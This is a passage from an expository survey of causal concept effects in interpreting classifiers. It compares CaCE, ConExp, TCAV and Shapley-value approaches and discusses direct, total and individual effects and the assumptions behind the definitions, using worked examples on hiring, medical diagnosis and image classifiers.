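The columns of the table are on different scales. CaCE and ConExp are changes in probability, so an entry of 0 means no change. TCAV is the proportion of images whose score rises with a step along the vector. Its neutral value is 0.5, and it would be 1.0 even if every image's score rose by only a millionth. The TCAV score of 0.766 in the top row therefore doesn't mean that TCAV overestimates an effect by 0.766. Goyal and colleagues also don't mention running the significance test that Kim and colleagues require, so 0.766 might not have differed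 reliably from 0.5. But the test would probably not have helped in the 90/10 case. If the "red" vector points partly towards horizontal bars every time the analyst retrains it, the scores will be consistently high and the concept will pass the test.

The derivative also measures the effect of a small intervention on the output, in which the activations move in one direction and the rest of the network stays the same. This is why Kim and colleagues call TCAV a "global perturbation method". TCAV therefore measures a causal effect, but it is the effect of moving along v. The evidence that moving along v amounts to adding the concept is an association in the example pictures. Even if v were perfect, a tiny step in the activations might have a different effect from a car appearing in the image, because the network's response may not be linear.

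In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a strong correlation did not make TCAV's scores misleading. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others random words replaced some of the captions. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions, which is an intervention. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and so did the TCAV score for the picture content. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score rose with it.

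The difference may come from the examples used for each concept. For the caption concept, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels, so the examples contained no recognisable cab or cucumber. If the examples of "red" in the 90/10 case came from the biased drawings, nine out of ten were horizontal. This would explain the score of 1.0, but confirming it would require an experiment with red bars balanced between the two orientations.

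### The dispute over feature relevance

Researchers who study models with simpler inputs have argued over the same distinction. A lender's model, for example, may take numerical features such as an applicant's income and age. Many analysts explain such a model's outputs with Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives each feature a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. To calculate the shares, they reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected score.

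The calculation needs an expected score when some features are still unknown. The observational approach, which corresponds to ConExp, averages the score over the cases that share the known values. The interventional approach, which corresponds to CaCE, sets the known features to their values and draws the others from the whole population.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the observational and interventional approaches on a model that outputs its first feature, f(x1, x2) = x1. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always agree. The average output is 0.5, and the input being explained has both features equal to 1. Under the observational approach, learning that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1 and raises the expected output to 1, so x2 is credited with 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Its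 Shapley value is the average of these, 0.25, although the model never uses x2. Under the interventional approach, setting x2 to 1 doesn't change the distribution of x1, so the Shapley value of x2 is 0. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a version in which the features agree only some of the time, and the interventional value of x2 is still 0.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional approach is the right one for explaining a model. SHAP, a popular software package, was designed to estimate the observational average and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. They think the approximation was correct and that other researchers were wrong to try to improve on it. Their claim covers only the model as a technical system, in which inputs cause outputs, and assumes nothing about how income and age affect each other in the world. Intervening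 is also easier here than with CaCE, because a feature is a number that can be overwritten directly.

The usual objection to the interventional approach is that it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 in the example. A model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would behave identically on all real data, yet the interventional values of the two features would swap. Someone who only runs the model on such data may see no point in distinguishing the two models. The difference matters once the features take different values, for instance because an applicant changes one of them.

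*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced the top features one by one with their average. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model that ranking puts first the features whose replacement changes the output most, but those are also the features a rejected applicant needs to know about.

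Their other experiment favoured the observational approach. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. Here the model was only a means of studying the disease. Even so, Chen and colleagues got similar results with interventional values by training a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

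### What associational measures are good for

The argument of Janzing and colleagues is convincing when the question is what changes a given classifier's output, which is the question CaCE addresses. ConExp is useful for other questions, which sometimes matter more. If a hospital's network gives lower scores to patients from one clinic, ConExp measures the gap those patients face, whether the cause is the clinic's scanner or the patients' health. It also predicts the average score for new images with the concept, if they come from the same population.

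Associations can also reveal when a model's inputs stand in for information its designers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Observational Shapley values still attributed part of the model's predictions to body mass index, because it correlates with the features the model does use. The same check could show that a lending model depends indirectly on a characteristic it is not supposed to consider, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

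Association can also help show what information a network contains. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the accuracy of the linear classifier behind a concept vector as a measure of how far the network has encoded the concept. Kim and colleagues found that such classifiers could detect colours in every layer, but detected objects better in later ones. A network can encode a concept without using it, so researchers test whether the concept matters by removing it from the representation and checking whether the output changes. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" is active for every picture of a cardinal, but the prediction depends on the crest.

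## Direct, total, average and individual effects

Changing one concept sometimes changes others. Adding a car to a photograph does not change the bicycles in it, but if a male job applicant had been a woman, she might also have had a different education and career, so the application would differ in more than the stated gender. Anyone who measures the effect of gender on a classifier that reads applications has to decide whether to count those other differences.

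In the 2020 equations they do not, because the intervention overwrites only C0 and leaves the other concepts as h set them. Written out, the average is:

```
CaCE(C0, f) = Σ P(c1, ..., ck) × ( E[f(g(1, c1, ..., ck, ε′))] − E[f(g(0, c1, ..., ck, ε′))] )
```

The sum runs over all combinations of the other concepts, and the bracket is the difference in output between images that share one combination and differ only in C0. This difference is a direct effect, the effect of a concept when all other concepts stay the same. CaCE is the average of these direct effects, weighted by how common each combination is in the population. Goyal and colleagues also describe a direct effect in their example of a classifier that recognises doctors. To find the effect of "male", they would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position.

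### When one concept causes another

In other models, each concept has its own equation, which can include other concepts. An intervention then changes the chosen concept and everything that depends on it. The resulting change in the output is the total effect.

Toker and colleagues use models of this kind. One generates interviews in which a human resources officer asks a working nurse for personal details. In one example, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender appears in the equation for the department. Gender is also a cause of the nurse's licence, but the licence stays the same. If a classifier scores the two interviews differently, the difference may come from the stated gender, the department or both.

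An invented example separates the two effects. A classifier scores job applications with the formula 0.3 + 0.05G + 0.4E, where G is the applicant's gender, coded 0 or 1, and E is 1 if the applicant has relevant experience. Setting G to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of having experience from 0.4 to 0.7. The average scores are:

```
do(G = 0):  0.3        + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46
do(G = 1):  0.3 + 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.63
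```

The total effect is 0.17. Changing the gender on each application while keeping the experience the same raises the score by 0.05, which is the direct effect. The other 0.12 comes from the additional experience. The 2020 definition gives 0.05, because overwriting G leaves E unchanged.

ConExp, the difference in average scores between the two groups of applicants, is 0.17 if nothing else influences both gender and experience. This equals the total effect but is more than three times the direct effect, so whether ConExp is wrong here depends on which effect the analyst wants. In the example of cars and bicycles, the association is misleading for either effect because neither object causes the other.

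### Which question each effect answers

The direct effect shows whether the classifier relies on the gender cue itself. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, connects it with discrimination law. He quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". In the hiring example, the answer depends on the direct effect of 0.05.

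The total effect measures how much gender changes applicants' outcomes, including through their careers. An employer who wants to know why one group gets fewer interviews needs the total effect, 0.17. Deleting gender from the applications would remove only the direct effect, 0.05, provided nothing else in the applications reveals gender. Pearl points out that the indirect effect, here 0.12, predicts the difference that would remain if employers were banned from asking about gender.

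*Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) separates an applicant's sex from the sex the hiring committee perceives. An experimenter can hide or falsify the perceived sex without changing anyone's qualifications. The same distinction helps with classifiers. "Gender stated in the application" has no effect on experience, so its direct and total effects are both 0.05. "The applicant's gender" has a total effect of 0.17. The analyst can remove much of the ambiguity by saying which of these is the concept.

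We can't tell from either number whether the classifier is fair. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines "total causal fairness" as a total effect of zero, but notes that part of an effect may be explainable. The indirect effect includes both this explainable part and any indirect discrimination, so the 0.12 could reflect a real need for experience or a requirement that excludes one group for no good reason. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) therefore measures indirect discrimination only along paths through "redlining attributes", which are proxies for group membership whose use isn't justified. Using this measure requires deciding which attributes those are.

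There can also be a direct effect when the total effect is zero. If the classifier subtracted 0.12 for G = 1 instead of adding 0.05, the penalty would cancel the benefit of the extra experience. Both groups would average 0.46, but equally experienced applicants from different groups would get different scores. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which encourage clots, so its total effect combines the suspected harm with this benefit.

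### Why neither is "the" effect

Pearl prefers the direct effect of the pill for scientific purposes because it reflects a stable biological relationship. The total effect varies with how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant. In the hiring example, the total effect likewise depends on the applicants as well as the classifier. A training programme that gave 70% of each group experience would reduce it from 0.17 to 0.05 without any change to the classifier.

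*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the total effect is the reliable one. Its example is the effect of "young" on a classifier of face images. If "young" is the only concept in the analysis, its whole effect counts as direct. If the analyst adds grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If the list covers every visible physical feature, no direct effect remains. The total effect is the same in all three analyses.

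These arguments are compatible. In the hiring example, the direct effect does not depend on how experience is distributed but does depend on the list of concepts, while the opposite is true of the total effect. If the 0.05 came from a writing style more common among applicants with G = 1, adding "writing style" to the list would reduce the direct effect to zero. A report of a direct effect should therefore list the concepts held fixed, and a report of a total effect should specify the population and the assumed causes.

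*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* describes an extreme case, a network in which information from the input can reach the output only through internal representations of the concepts. If these representations count as the intermediate steps, the input's direct effect is zero whatever the network has learned.

### When effects do not add up

In the hiring formula, gender adds 0.05 whether or not the applicant has experience. A neural network may respond to gender differently depending on the rest of the application. Suppose the classifier adds a further 0.1 when both G and E are 1. The direct effect then depends on the level of experience:

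| Experience while G changes from 0 to 1 | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody has any | 0.05 |
| Everybody has some | 0.15 |
| As it would be under G = 0 (40% have some) | 0.09 |
| As it would be under G = 1 (70% have some) | 0.12 |
| As in a population with equal numbers of each gender (55% have some) | 0.105 |

Pearl calls the first two effects "controlled direct effects" because the analyst chooses the level of experience. The third is the natural direct effect, which uses the experience each applicant would have under the starting value of G. The last row gives the CaCE under the 2020 equations.

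The total effect is now 0.24, because the average score rises from 0.46 to 0.70. The natural indirect effect, in which G stays at 0 but experience rises to the level it would have under G = 1, is 0.12. Adding the natural direct effect of 0.09 gives 0.21, and the remaining 0.03 arises only when gender and experience change together. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models. In general, the total is the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from G = 1 to G = 0. Here that is 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24.

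In *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, Peña (2023) argues that existing measures of the indirect effect suit only some cases, and proposes new ones. The 0.03 in the example could reasonably count as direct, indirect or neither, so splitting the total effect into percentages can suggest more precision than is justified.

The choice between direct and total effects determines which parts of an input must stay the same. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, ask a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed. They tell it to preserve the confounders but let the consequences of the changed concept vary when they want the total effect, and to preserve both when they want the direct effect. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) makes similar comparisons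 with generated images. The direct version changes one concept and keeps its consequences at their observed values, and the indirect version changes only the consequences.

Estimating the direct effect usually requires less knowledge than estimating the total effect. An analyst can change the gender stated in an application without knowing how gender affects careers. To find the total effect, the analyst also needs to know what experience this applicant would have had if their gender had been different.

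### The effect on a single input

All the effects so far are averages over a population. An applicant who has just been rejected wants to know whether gender affected that particular score. Abraham and colleagues consider this kind of question central, and define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) to answer it. In slightly adapted notation:

```
ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E_g[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)
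```

Here x is an actual input in which the concept C has the value c, and u is the circumstances that produced it, such as one person's evening at a restaurant. The first term is the classifier's average output for the reviews that the person could have written about the same evening if, say, the food had been bad instead of good. The second is its output for the review that the person actually wrote.

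Nobody can relive the evening with worse food, so Abraham and colleagues also define an empirical version. It uses a counterfactual pair, which consists of two inputs, x and x′, from the same circumstances. They differ in the value given to one concept and in whatever that change brings about:

```
empirical ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)
```

Goyal and colleagues calculated such differences for photographs of faces. They trained one network on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one photograph of a person with glasses, the network gave "woman" a probability of 0.88. After a generative model removed the glasses, the probability was 0.40, so the estimated effect of the glasses for this photograph was 0.48. For another photograph and a network trained on less biased data, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.92, a difference of 0.02.

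An individual effect can be direct or total, depending on how the pair was made. Abraham and colleagues asked people to edit one aspect of a review and hold everything else constant, so their pairs give something closer to a direct effect. Toker and colleagues built pairs that give total effects, because changing the concept also changes its consequences.

Averaging the individual effects should give the population effect, a requirement that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) calls interventional consistency. But the average has to cover the whole population. In the earlier invented example with cars and bicycles, adding a car to the 50 images without one raises the "bicycle" score by 0.27 on average, because 45 of them contain no bicycle. Removing the car from the images that have one lowers the score by only 0.03 on average. CaCE is the average of these two effects,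 0.15.

### Why the noise must stay the same

An individual effect has to use the same noise for both inputs, because otherwise it compares two different cases.

The nurse interviews show how this works. For African American nurses, the equation that Toker and colleagues use for the department reduces to:

```
department = round(0.5G + 0.4 + noise)
```

G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and the departments include family practice (0), intensive care (1) and psychiatry (2). Suppose a male nurse has noise of 0.8. The sum is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. If the nurse were a woman with the same noise, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. For a second nurse with noise of 0.2, the sum would be 1.1 for a man and 0.6 for a woman. Both round to intensive care, so gender has no effect on this nurse's department.

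If the woman instead got new noise of −0.1, the sum would be 0.3 and she would work in family practice. The comparison would mix the effect of gender with the effect of the new noise. To avoid this, Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps. Abduction recovers the noise behind the original case, action sets the concept to its new value, and prediction uses the original noise to recalculate everything that depends on the concept. Abduction is easy for them because they recorded the noise when they created each case.

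They also have to control how the texts are written, since a language model normally picks its words partly at random. They give GPT-4o the same template and personal details for both texts, and turn off the random choice of words. Other wording can still change. In one pair, removing slight weakness from a patient's symptoms also led GPT-4o to add a sentence about how fulfilling the patient finds their work. Because GPT-4o is part of the generative process, the added sentence counts as part of the effect of weakness. Someone interested in the symptom alone would probably want to exclude it.

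If u leaves some randomness in the text, the definition of ICaCE can give a nonzero effect even when the concept stays the same. In an invented example, a classifier predicts 4.6 stars for a diner's actual review, but an average of 4.2 for the reviews that the same diner might have written about the same evening. Changing the food from good to good then has an individual effect of −0.4, only because ICaCE compares one text with the average of many. Such differences cancel out across many diners, so they do not distort CaCE.

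An analyst can estimate an average effect by generating one set of inputs with the concept and a separate set without it, as in a medical trial with two groups of patients. Estimating an individual effect requires the counterfactual version of one particular input. Gat and colleagues note that true counterfactuals require complete knowledge of the process that generated the text, which is impractical for real problems, so they and other researchers use approximations.

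### Effects that cancel

Average scores can be identical for classifiers that treat individual inputs very differently. In another invented example, classifier A ignores a concept and classifier B does not:

| | Score without the concept | Score with the concept | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, half the inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Classifier A, the other half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
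| Classifier B, half the inputs | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| Classifier B, the other half | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The CaCE is zero for both classifiers. Classifier B might, for example, raise the predicted rating when a review calls a snack bar cheap and lower it when a review calls a luxury restaurant cheap. Comparing separate sets of inputs with and without the concept could not distinguish the classifiers, because half the scores in each set are 0.25 and half are 0.75. Comparing counterfactual pairs would distinguish them.

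The absolute causal concept effect of Abraham and colleagues does not solve this problem. It measures the overall size of a concept's effect, whichever values the concept moves between, rather than the effect on one input or the average effect of a particular change.

```
absolute effect = average over pairs of values {c, c′} of |CaCE(c → c′)|
```

The formula averages over inputs before it takes absolute values, so classifier B's effects of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, and its absolute effect is zero.

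To detect what classifier B does, the analyst has to average the absolute values of the individual effects. This gives 0.5 for classifier B and 0 for classifier A. Toker and colleagues calculate a sensitivity score this way, but they also sum the absolute changes in probability across all classes. For classifier B with two classes, their score would be 1.0, because each gain for one class is an equal loss for the other.

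Averaging absolute values can make a concept that the classifier ignores appear to have an effect. If flaws in the edits randomly raise or lower the score by 0.05, such a concept has a CaCE close to zero but an average absolute effect of 0.05. A small average absolute effect may therefore reflect only flaws in the edits. One way to check is to edit inputs in the same way without changing the concept and measure how much the scores change.

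### When the label causes the concept

In the hiring example, experience is one of the things that make an applicant suitable, so the concept comes before the label. In medical diagnosis, the order is reversed. Migraine causes headaches, and the classifier has to infer the disease from the symptoms:

```
disease ───> headache ─────────┐
   │                           ├───> text  ═══>  predicted disease
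   └───────> other symptoms ───┘
```

Intervening to remove the headache deletes the arrow from the disease to the headache and leaves the disease unchanged. The prediction may still change because the text no longer mentions a headache. An intervention on one symptom can also affect another. In the model Toker and colleagues use, sensitivity to light contributes to headaches, so changing it can change the headache, but it cannot change the disease.

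Suppose that half of all patients have migraine, and that headaches occur in 80% of patients with migraine and 20% of the others. A classifier that makes the best use of headaches alone gives migraine a probability of 0.8 if the text mentions a headache and 0.2 if it does not. The CaCE of headache on the prediction is therefore 0.6, even though headaches have no effect on whether a patient has migraine.

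If an intervention gave every patient a headache, the classifier would predict a migraine probability of 0.8 for everyone, although only half have migraine. This does not matter as long as headaches arise in the usual way, but it would if patients started to mention headaches to get a prescription. They could then raise their predicted probability by 0.6.

The disease can also act as a confounder. Suppose sensitivity to light is as common as headaches in each group of patients, and the two occur independently within each group. A second classifier uses only sensitivity to light, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For this classifier, the CaCE of headache is zero, but ConExp is about 0.22, because patients with headaches are more likely to have migraine and so to be sensitive to light. Comparing only patients with the same disease would remove the difference.

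The disease itself can be the concept under study. For the classifier that uses headaches, the average prediction would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if everyone were given migraine and 0.32 if nobody were, so the total effect is 0.36. But if the text describes only symptoms, changing the disease while keeping the symptoms the same leaves the text unchanged, so the direct effect is zero. Under the 2020 equations, with the symptoms among the other concepts, the CaCE of migraine on the classifier's prediction of migraine would therefore be zero.

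## What the definition assumes

Definition 1 fits on one line, but it depends on a particular account of how inputs come about and what it means to change them. Five premises have to hold before a CaCE is a definite number that tells someone something useful about a classifier:

1. Concepts cause inputs.
2. One concept can change while the others stay as they were.
3. The change has one meaning.
4. The concept reaches the output only through the input.
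5. The altered inputs are ones on which the classifier's behaviour is of interest.

### Do concepts cause inputs?

Goyal and colleagues take the idea that concepts cause images from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), which uses the example of a person who intends to write a 7 and so produces an image of one. If a post office starts to receive more 7s, the 7s look the same as before, but an ambiguous squiggle is now more likely to be a 7. The step from label to image stays the same when the mix of digits changes, as one would expect of a causal mechanism.

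*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) says that a dominant view of digit recognition is that the label causes the image, but it also describes the opposite view. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) takes the opposite view of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because people assigned its labels after looking at the images. The two views are compatible because "label" means the digit the writer intended in the first view and the digit an onlooker reported in the second. CaCE needs a concept that comes before the image, as the writer's intention does. The concept labels in a dataset are usually onlookers' answers, so they are only evidence of the concept and may be wrong.

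Some of the concepts that Goyal and colleagues mention, such as "brightness above some threshold", do not seem to cause the image. If brightness means the average pixel value, the pixels determine the brightness rather than the reverse. Colour raises the same doubt, since a red bar is red because its pixels have certain values. In an example with coloured digits, *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes colour as a feature of the image that the digit generates, whereas Goyal and colleagues treat colour as one of the image's causes.

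Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain the distinction between causes and constituents that underlies this objection. A cause exists independently of its effect and comes before it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constituent is part of what makes something the thing it is. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but do not cause it. On this account, the pixel values are constituents of the brightness, and neither causes the other.

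The objection loses its force if g is an editing procedure. Let I₀ be an existing image and c an instruction, such as "make the bar red" or "brighten the picture":

```
I = edit(I₀, c)

CaCE = E[f(edit(I₀, 1))] − E[f(edit(I₀, 0))]
```

The instruction comes before the new image and helps to produce it, so it is a cause in the ordinary sense. The experiment with the bars worked this way, because the program needed a colour before it could draw them. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* uses a similar procedure on digits. It trains a "manipulator" to make the smallest change to an image that leads people to see a 7 in it, or to stop seeing one. Here, whether an image shows a 7 depends on how people respond to it and not on anyone's intention, but the intervention still makes sense.

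Under this reading, "concepts cause inputs" describes the editing procedure rather than how photographs arise. The premise is then easy to satisfy, but the analyst has to check that the edited image has the property named in the instruction.

### Intention and perception in text

For text, the obvious thing that comes before the words is what the writer meant. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, study questions such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster response. They separate the writer's intention to be polite from the reader's perception of politeness:

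```
writer's intention ───> text ───> reader's perception ───> outcome
```

The effect of intention is the change in the outcome if someone tells writers to be polite, and the effect of perception is the change if readers perceive the text as polite. Pryzant and colleagues want to measure the effect of intention because it corresponds to an experiment that someone could in theory carry out. The two effects are equal if readers perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it.

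Pryzant and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for the sentiment of product reviews, where the writer also gives a star rating. It is less safe elsewhere. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020) compares what people intended by their online comments with what others perceived. Some features of the wording, such as hedging, were related to both in similar ways, but predictions of what writers intended were worse when they were based on labels of what readers perceived.

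CaCE measures a concept's effect on a classifier's output instead of on a reader's response. Suppose a classifier's "urgent" score is 0.20 higher for complaints that people perceive as polite. Suppose also that 90% of complaints come across as polite when the writer tries to be polite, compared with 30% when the writer does not try. The effect of the intention is (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.20 = 0.12, and the effect of perceived politeness is 0.20. Both are legitimate CaCEs, but of different concepts. A company that advises customers on how to write complaints would want the 0.12 figure, and someone studying how the classifier responds to polite language would want the 0.20 figure.

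### Changing one concept alone

The 2020 equations overwrite one concept and leave the rest as h set them. Goyal and colleagues call this an important assumption and concede that it might fail if some concepts are mutually exclusive. Suppose that "day" and "night" are separate concepts and that h has produced a daytime scene:

```
(night, day) = (0, 1)       as h set them
(night, day) = (1, 1)       after do(night = 1)
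```

The definition needs the generating function g to return an input for every combination of concepts that the intervention can create. If "day" and "night" are separate concepts, an intervention can turn both on, but no photograph shows a single place in both daytime and night time. The usual remedy is to merge the two into one concept, "time of day", with values such as day, dusk and night, so that changing it to night automatically removes the day. "The effect of night" is then undefined until someone specifies whether night is compared with day or with dusk.

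The same failure occurs when one concept implies another. An analyst cannot remove the car from an image and keep the sports car. Other concepts can be changed separately, but only awkwardly. An analyst could easily remove the sink from a picture of a kitchen, but it is hard to say what removing "kitchen" would mean while the sink, cooker and fridge stay. A smile presents a similar problem if the other concepts include the shape of the mouth and cheeks. An editor could change the overall verdict of a restaurant review and leave the opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise alone, but the review might then praise every aspect of the restaurant and still say the reviewer hated it.

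In these cases the concept consists, wholly or partly, of other concepts on the list. The analyst can remove the parts from the list, so that they change along with the whole, or study the parts instead. Either choice gives a definite effect, but that effect depends on which concepts are listed.

Unusual combinations are a separate matter. A car in a bathroom is improbable, but "car" and "bathroom" keep their meanings and an image editor can produce the picture.

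### One word, several changes

Even when a concept can change alone, there may be several ways to change it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend lowering it. Unknown to the researchers, total cholesterol is made up of two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The figures are hypothetical:

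| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a probability of heart disease of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the method. With the shares of high HDL and high LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the rate in the population is about 0.48, so setting cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal that another diet might have the opposite effect, because it would produce a single figure for the diet or drug it used.

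"Add a car" is ambiguous in the same way. In an invented example, adding a small car raises a classifier's score by 0.02 and adding a large one raises it by 0.30. The effect of adding a car then depends on the mix:

```
80% small, 20% large:   0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076
20% small, 80% large:   0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.244
```

Spirtes and Scheines list several honest ways to answer an ambiguous question. One can report the whole range (here 0.02 to 0.30), average the possible values with stated weights, or say that the question has no determinate answer. Reporting one possible value as if it were the only one is misleading.

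CaCE averages the effect over cars of different sizes, weighted by how often the generative process g produces each size. The noise ε′ in g determines the size of each car, so the result depends on g. Two analysts with the same classifier and the same scenes could correctly report 0.076 and 0.244 if they used different generative processes. Goyal and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by pasting in a single fixed picture, which measures only one version of the change.

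An abstract concept such as brightness is also ambiguous. Suppose an image has four pixels, each with brightness 0.4, and counts as bright if their average is above 0.5. Raising all four pixels to 0.55 looks like better lighting, while raising just one to 1.0 looks like a lamp, but both edits give an average of 0.55. The handwritten 7 is ambiguous too. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) points out that the digit class is not what drives the hand. The class is a broad category that covers many different brain states, presumably including those of people who cross their 7s and people who don't.

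Ambiguity does no harm if every version of the change has the same effect. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines make heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching the medium level give a probability of 0.3. The effect on heart disease is then well defined, but the effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. Likewise, a car's size might affect a classifier's "bicycle" score but not its "street" score. An analyst can check by calculating the effect separately for small and large cars. If the results are close, "the effect of a car" is a reasonable summary for those sizes. If they differ as much as 0.02 and 0.30, the separate figures are more useful than any average.

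### Only through the input

The definition assumes that concepts affect the output only through the input. This is the safest of its assumptions, because a fixed classifier receives nothing else. A text classifier given a customer's complaint has only the text to go on, whereas a person reading it may already know the customer from an earlier phone call.

CaCE measures a concept's effect on the output of a trained network, whose weights do not change when cars are added to test images. Cars in the training photographs also had a causal effect on the classifier, but CaCE does not measure it. Measuring it would mean training a new network on different photographs.

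The premise that the output depends only on the image I can fail when f is just one part of the system. A hospital's software might combine an X-ray with the name of the clinic, and the lighting in the X-ray room could be correlated with both. Counting everything the system receives as part of the input solves this problem. The premise can also fail when a network adjusts each image's activations using averages over the batch of images processed with it. Adding cars to every image in the batch would then change an image's score partly through the other images, so f(I) would not be a function of I alone. Using fixed averages restores the premise.

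Flaws in an edit, such as a smear where a car used to be, do not violate this premise, because they are part of the image.

### Inputs of interest

The intervention do(car = 1) puts a car in every scene, including bathrooms and mountain tops. If adding a car raises a classifier's "bicycle" score by 0.6 indoors but has no effect outdoors, and 5% of the scenes are indoors, the CaCE is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. All of that effect comes from pictures of cars in rooms, so someone who will only use the classifier on ordinary photographs has little reason to care about it.

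In the most biased set of coloured-bar drawings, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. If the two orientations are equally common, 1 image in 200 shows a red vertical bar. An intervention that makes every bar red raises that share to half. The CaCE therefore depends heavily on the network's output for drawings that were very rare in training.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses an example of an intervention that goes too far. A student is distressed because her classmates tease her about a large birthmark. If someone removed the birthmark but the classmates kept teasing her about it, she would probably be distressed in a new way, because they would be mocking her for something she did not have. Weinberger concludes that anyone interested in the ordinary social effects of a birthmark can ignore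 this strange situation.

By the same reasoning, an analyst can average only over scenes where the concept could plausibly be either present or absent. For cars, that would mean streets and car parks but not bathrooms. But if two concepts almost always occur together, only the unusual inputs can reveal which of them the classifier uses. Excluding red vertical bars as unrealistic, for example, would hide whether the network responds to colour or to orientation, which matters as soon as the mix of images changes.

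The definition therefore assumes that the population suits the analyst's purpose. If it doesn't, the analyst can still calculate the average, whatever the classifier does with a car in a bathroom, but the result won't be useful.

### Male and female doctors

The effect of "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors is harder to measure. Goyal and colleagues' ideal intervention would replace a male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They call this difficult, but think it is worth approximating with a generative model.

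Several of the premises hold fairly easily. A person's sex affects the photograph through the face and body, the classifier receives only pixels, and photographs of female doctors are of interest. It is less clear that sex can change on its own or that such a change has a single meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is a separable cause. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal graph has a direct path from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. Analysts hold the department fixed to find the direct effect. This requires modularity, meaning that one can change each mechanism in the graph without altering the others.

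Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails because some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is. They compare sex with being Catholic. It makes little sense to ask for the effect of Catholicism apart from belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and the role of the Pope, because these are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, they argue, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. Without such patterns, "sex" would refer to a different social category, which might have different effects.

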